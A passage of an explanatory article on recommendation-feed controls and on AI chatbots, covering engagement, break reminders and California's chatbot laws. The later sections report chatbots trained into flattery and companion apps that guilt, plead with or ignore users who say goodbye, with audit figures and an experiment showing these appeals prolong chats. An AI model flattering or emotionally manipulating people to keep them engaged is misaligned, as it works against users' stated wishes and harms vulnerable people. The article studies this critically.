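| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The automated accounts were far more persistent than most people. They pressed "not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube, and some probably watched videos like the ones they had rejected. Liu and colleagues collected only 50 homepage recommendations for each method and topic at each stage, so their figures are less precise than they look.

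Mozilla found the controls less effective in the sidebar beside a playing video than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect in the sidebar. They therefore have more influence on what people see when they open YouTube than on what it recommends next, when people may already be finding it hard to stop.

Tubefilter (2022) reported that Mozilla found a bad recommendation rate of 39 percent in the control group and 22 percent with "don't recommend channel". Those rates don't show how common unwanted videos were on YouTube, because they apply only to the reviewed pairs, which Mozilla had selected with the help of a model that looked for similar videos. Across all recommendations, Mozilla estimated a control-group rate of only about 2.3 percent.

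YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. That policy is sensible when a user clicks once out of irritation, but less helpful when someone has thought about it and wants to stop seeing a topic.

### Few people press the buttons

In a survey of American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44 percent did not know that YouTube had a "not interested" button. Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it to deal with them. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

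Data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, also suggest that people seldom give negative feedback. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that about 29 percent of users did so on at least one video, although the average user watched 7,417 videos during the period.

Users give little feedback partly because of how the controls are designed. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. After excluding the people who gave the most feedback, Mozilla found that those with the button sent 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 23 for those without it. It found no significant difference in how much the two groups watched, so making feedback easier did not obviously hurt YouTube.

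### When what users say conflicts with what they watch

An audit of TikTok comes close to testing whether a feed changes when a user's preferences change but their behaviour does not. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Northeastern University controlled accounts on TikTok's mobile app and trained the feed to recommend videos for someone who liked cooking, fitness or sports betting.

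Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the "For You" feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each rose to 44.5 percent of their accounts' feeds, and fitness rose to 38 percent. In the feed of an account that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5 percent, and betting and fitness made up 1.5 percent each.

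The researchers then copied the accounts' viewing histories to new accounts, so that several could start from the same point and behave differently. In an initial test with cooking, 30.5 percent of the next 200 videos were about cooking for accounts that kept watching the topic. The share was 16 percent for accounts that skipped cooking videos and 4.75 percent for those that marked them "not interested", about the same as for an account with no history.

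In the study, the accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before rejecting it. Their viewing still resembled a cooking enthusiast's, but their recommendations reflected the rejections instead. This is good evidence that a stated preference can outweigh viewing behavior in a feed known for learning from what people watch.

The effect was less reliable in the full experiment, which the researchers ran five times for each topic. In 10 of the 15 runs, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching the topic while matching accounts continued to object. The topic returned significantly more often in 11 of 15 runs among accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 among those that had pressed "not interested".

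This return, which Kaplan and colleagues call a relapse, isn't always a fault. Someone who was tired of cooking videos in March may want them again in June, and the feed should then show them. But someone who rejected betting videos because they were losing money may watch one at midnight and still not want any more. Because the viewing record is the same in both cases, the platform could ask before bringing a topic back, or let users choose a block that lasts until they remove it.

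The button may be less effective for real people than it was for these accounts. Users have to open TikTok's "Share" menu or long-press a video to reach it, and few would do that for every unwanted video. But real users also have other interests that could fill the feed instead, whereas the researchers gave their accounts nothing new to like.

### Choosing topics and typing requests

Newer controls let people state a preference before an unwanted video appears. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for Reels in December 2025 and had extended it to the Explore page and the main feed by June 2026. The feature shows people an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Some recommended posts carry a label naming the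 topic they came from.

The summary is useful because it lets people compare what the system has inferred with what they would choose. A man who sees "street arguments" at the top of his list may realise how often he watches them. But he can only make the corrections the tool allows. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. For someone who joined Instagram to keep up with friends, that may be the most important request.

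Meta has also planned to let users of Threads, its text-based app, write requests in posts tagged "dear algo", according to Bang Premier's *Instagram to provide users with more control over Reels algorithm*.

TikTok's "Manage Topics" offers just over ten broad categories, such as travel, nature and sports. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) says these settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely" but can affect how often they appear. The keyword filters are stricter, and an AI version also catches synonyms. The filters would work better for a user who wants fewer quarrels, because quarrels can appear in both travel and sports videos.

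There is little public evidence that these newer tools work. TikTok reports that people have filtered more than 200 million words, but that figure measures use, not whether unwanted videos disappear. Instagram's announcement gives no results. Either company could offer its tool to a random group of users, then ask them and a comparison group a month later whether their feeds showed what they wanted. It could also check whether requests still changed the feeds of people who kept watching what they had asked to avoid.

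### The European Commission's case against the "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes". According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of a type of content the more someone interacts with it. The Commission is most concerned about repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

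When a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's recommender treats this as what the Commission calls "positive signs of interest" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). But engagement is an ambiguous signal, so a teenager who watches such a video to the end because it upsets them may then get another.

*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes research by the human rights organisation Amnesty International in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour.

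But a feed that keeps offering similar videos doesn't always lead people deeper into a harmful topic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) found that only about 10 to 20 percent of videos fell outside a user's apparent interests. But when accounts showed an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic, cooking videos replaced the polarising ones. How much harmful content a vulnerable user sees may depend on whether they watch anything else and on how TikTok treats the topic. The audit covered subjects such as vaccines and climate change, so its findings may not apply to videos about sadness.

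The Commission found that TikTok's existing measures, including the "not interested" button, did not effectively reduce how often the feed recommended harmful content. It wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make controls more accessible (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

A button can work for the few people who use it constantly and still do little for users as a whole, which could explain why this seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' results. If so, making the button easier to find would help, though someone drawn to upsetting videos may be the least likely to reject them.

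Giving explicit preferences more weight would bring the ranking closer to what people endorse, if they have expressed any. Dropping viewing time would remove a signal that people give without deciding to. But that alone would not end the feedback loop, because likes also contribute to it.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

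### What happened when Meta removed the ranking

Another option is to show the newest posts first instead of predicting what each person will respond to. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They randomly assigned consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to get this feed or keep the usual ranking for three months around the 2020 election.

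Time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, close to the 16 percent reduction from Phone Dashboard's limits. A change to the ranking can therefore reduce use about as much as a good time limit, without any prompt to stop.

Without the usual ranking, people on both platforms saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The ranking had probably been limiting posts from some unreliable sources and promoting some hostile posts. Polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

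Few people would ask for less incivility and more misinformation, but users who switch to a chronological feed get both.

### The feed that Meta must offer teenagers

In early December 2026, Instagram let American teenagers opt out of its algorithm, the first change under Meta's settlement with the states (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Teenagers can make a non-personalised feed their default, and parents can require it. Meta says it will periodically remind teenagers of the option.

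In September, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, warned that a chronological feed can halve engagement and leave people much less satisfied (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). At the time, Australia was consulting on whether to make platforms offer such a feed.

A fall of half is much larger than the fall of a tenth in the 2020 experiment, but the two figures measure different things, and Instagram has changed since. It launched Reels only weeks before that experiment began, and a chronological feed may lose more now that people watch so many videos by strangers. Mosseri also has an interest in defending the ranking, but his point about satisfaction deserves a proper test. If people miss the personalised feed after a month without it, some of what it gave them was probably worth having. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, users only slightly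 preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones.

The reminders make this option more informative than a setting teenagers have to find themselves. If a teenager chooses the non-personalised feed and keeps it after several reminders, that is fair evidence that they prefer it to the usual one. Meta would have to separately count the teenagers whose parents required it. Low take-up would be harder to interpret, since a teenager might dislike both feeds.

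Removing personalisation stops impulsive behaviour from shaping the feed, but it doesn't make the feed reflect what users want on reflection. Suppose a girl follows a bicycle mechanic who posts one lesson a week and an account that posts ten quarrels a day. In chronological order, she gets 70 quarrels for every lesson. Replying to the quarrels no longer brings her more of them, but the order also stays the same if she decides she has had enough. She can filter out the quarrels by unfollowing the account, but she would lose anything else it posts and still wouldn't find other mechanics.

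To show the girl more lessons, the system needs to know that she wants them, so it has to personalise her feed in some way. Dittmer calls for feeds that use "expressly signaled preferences" instead of intrusive profiling. Such a feed would still be personalised, but based on what she asked for rather than what she couldn't help replying to.

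## Do AI chatbots face the same problem, and do break reminders help?

People can tell a chatbot what they want in ordinary words, so someone who asks for a bicycle repair lesson can get only that. But a chatbot can still favour momentary preferences, because developers train it partly on what people like at the time and may judge new versions by how often people come back.

### How a chatbot learns to please people in the moment

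Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that generate text. To improve the replies, developers commonly show people two answers to the same message and ask which is better. They fit a second model to these choices so that it gives every reply a score r, then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

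P(person prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a man asks a chatbot at midnight whether he was right in an argument with his sister. Reply A takes his side, and reply B says he had a point but should ring her and apologise. If developers ask people like him which reply they prefer as they read them, and 70 percent choose A, then A's score is 0.85 higher than B's and training makes the chatbot more likely to take his side. If developers instead ask the same people a week later, and 60 percent choose B, then B's score is 0.41 higher and training has the opposite effect.

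Shirali points out that this kind of training assumes people's preferences are consistent. One of his examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback, according to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It also said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, rather than relying only on whether people liked an answer in the moment.

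Training a chatbot on users' approval doesn't necessarily make conversations longer, since people may give their highest rating to a one-line answer. Conversations can also get longer for other reasons, such as replies that end by offering something more. For example, a woman might get the travel plan she asked for, followed by an offer of a packing list, then another offer after that. If she accepts each offer 80 percent of the time and stops when she declines one, the conversation runs four exchanges longer on average (0.8 ÷ 0.2). She may be glad of the packing list, but a company that only counts messages can't tell whether she is.

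### Where the comparison with a feed breaks down

A feed mostly has to infer what people want from what they do. A chatbot can ask whether a student wants the answer to a problem or help working it out, and if she changes her mind, she can say so instead of skipping dozens of videos until a feed adjusts. She can also ask it at noon not to discuss football with her after ten at night. If she can cancel that request at midnight, it is only a soft limit, but it applies to what the conversation is about as well as how long it lasts.

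A chatbot can also suggest stopping. It might tell the man who argued with his sister that he has a plan and should sleep before calling her. A timer on a feed doesn't change the ranking, but training a model to finish when people have what they came for changes the system itself. Unlike a pop-up that other software places over the conversation, this training would, if it worked, be direct evidence that the system can serve a reflective preference.

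### What developers say they aim for

In the same August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it wrote. This makes commercial sense for a company that sells subscriptions.

But OpenAI also said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that frequency of use may be a better indicator of dependence than session length. Participants who felt dependent on chatbots reported using them several times a day. A rise in return visits could therefore mean that a chatbot has become more useful, that people find it harder to do without, or both.

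On the day of the statement, OpenAI introduced break reminders for long sessions. In a pop-up, it told users that they had been chatting for a while and asked whether this was a good time for a break. The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither clearly means "stop", so counting clicks wouldn't show how many people took a break. OpenAI did not say how long a session had to be before one appeared, and it published no figures on the reminders' effect.

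In the statement, OpenAI also described changes to how ChatGPT itself responds. If someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, for example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help them think the question through instead of answering it.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes closer to the language of reflective preferences. Anthropic does not want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and it considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This is what Anthropic intends, and the company would have to ask Claude's users to find out whether they do endorse their reliance.

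### A month of daily conversations

To test how a chatbot's design affects people, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. Some could choose any topic, some got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

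People talked for an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Because they were randomly assigned to a version, this is good evidence that a more engaging manner lengthens conversations, here by about 42 percent compared with text.

Although people had longer conversations with the voice versions, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of the month than people with text. This comparison is less reliable than the one for time, because the researchers adjusted it for how long people used the chatbot, which the voices had changed. People who talk for six minutes by voice may differ from those who type for six minutes, even though the original groups were alike.

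The best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more likely to use it compulsively, and they socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, so this is a correlation. They accounted for people's earlier scores, which makes it less likely that heavy users had simply been lonelier from the start. But loneliness that began during the month could still have caused the heavier use. For example, a man whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and turn to the chatbot for company.

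Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. The study can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change, because everyone in it used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

Even the heavy users in the study also spent fairly little time with ChatGPT. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the person who used it most averaged just under 28. Most had never used a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to one for hours.

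Strong attachment seems rare but not negligible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment.

### When people say goodbye

Someone who types "I'm heading off now" has stated a preference to leave about as clearly as possible. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond. Across three chatbots, between 11 and 23 percent of real conversations included a goodbye, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

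The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. On Flourish, an app for mental well-being, it was zero. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the five apps other than Flourish.

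The audit doesn't establish why the apps replied this way. A company may have trained its model to keep people talking, but several of these apps let users write their own characters, and some users may have written clingy ones. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without protest.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

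| Reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

Every appeal kept people longer than the friendly farewell did, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. When the chatbot promised one more thing, people stayed because they were curious. Other appeals made people angry, and they stayed long enough to object. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had continued after an appeal. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

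The experiment was partly artificial because the researchers told people when to say goodbye. Some may have been happy to continue, and others may have wanted to leave much earlier. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that a system can gain engagement by working against what people say they want. A company that judged replies by how many messages followed would choose replies like "one more thing".

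In another experiment, the appeals also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. A company that measured retention over months might therefore drop some of them. But people reacted worst to needy or coercive language, so the appeal to curiosity, which kept people longest, may be among the least likely to drive users away.

### California's three-hour reminder

California's SB 243, a 2025 law, requires companion chatbot companies to show break reminders to users they know are under 18. By default, a notice must appear at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

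The law requires a notice but not a pause, so a teenager can continue immediately, as most apparently did after TikTok's 60-minute prompt. The notice also appears only after three hours. Nobody in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged half an hour a day, so probably few of them would have seen it. Like Instagram's Take a Break, it would also miss teenagers who make many short visits, even though frequent visits may be a better sign of dependence than long ones.

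Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, object to the other half of the notice, which tells people that the chatbot isn't human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, they argue that this reminder may be ineffective or even harmful, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People who seek out a chatbot already know what it is. Someone who is isolated and upset may feel worse when reminded that their only listener is a machine.

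*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a case that fits the first part of this argument. A Reddit user had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year. They knew it wasn't human but still grieved when an update made it colder.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not run a trial, and their objection doesn't apply to a notice that only suggests a break. They want researchers to study how to word reminders, when to send them and when to hold them back. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

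California decided to go further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills that included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. One of the bills, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. The law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour notice.

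From July 2027, Adam's Law will by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent will be able to change these limits. Companies will also have to provide usage reminders and turn off push notifications by default, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026).

The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Telling a child who says goodbye that they are leaving too soon would probably count as discouraging breaks. Adults will still get such replies unless companies change them for everyone.

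### A reminder or a better-behaved chatbot?

A chatbot's behavior can undermine a break reminder. If a pop-up suggests a break and the companion chatbot then begs the user to stay, the user has to resist both the urge to continue and its plea. A chatbot that says a friendly goodbye helps people leave whenever they decide to, with or without a reminder.

The experiments by Fang and colleagues and De Freitas and colleagues varied how the chatbot behaved, but neither tested a break reminder. They support the conclusion that an engaging voice lengthens conversations and emotional appeals delay people who are leaving. They don't show that a chatbot that suggests stopping would make anyone less dependent on it, which would take months to test. Another experiment, *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, compared different styles of reply, but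 its conversations had only three turns, too few to establish dependence.

Changing how a chatbot behaves can also harm users in ways that a pop-up doesn't. The Reddit user whose companion became distant felt rejected and manipulated, and stopped using it altogether. De Freitas and colleagues mention similar grief among Replika users after the app removed erotic role play. A model that often suggests stopping could interrupt someone who is working well, or send away a person in distress who has nobody else to talk to at that hour.

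Reminders are easier to enforce than limits on excessive praise, because an inspector can leave a conversation running and see whether the notice appears. Deciding whether praise is excessive takes judgement and a large sample of conversations. But the audit of replies to goodbyes shows that outsiders can check some kinds of conduct, since two people independently sorted the replies and agreed on nearly all of them.

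A company could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning users a break reminder, a chatbot trained to finish when they have what they came for, both, or neither. It would need to record return visits as well as session length, and ask people a few days later whether they were glad they had stopped or carried on. Adam's Law may prompt some tests, because it requires an independent audit by January 2029 that documents how companies tested their protections for children. The public will see only a high-level summary, which need not include the figures.
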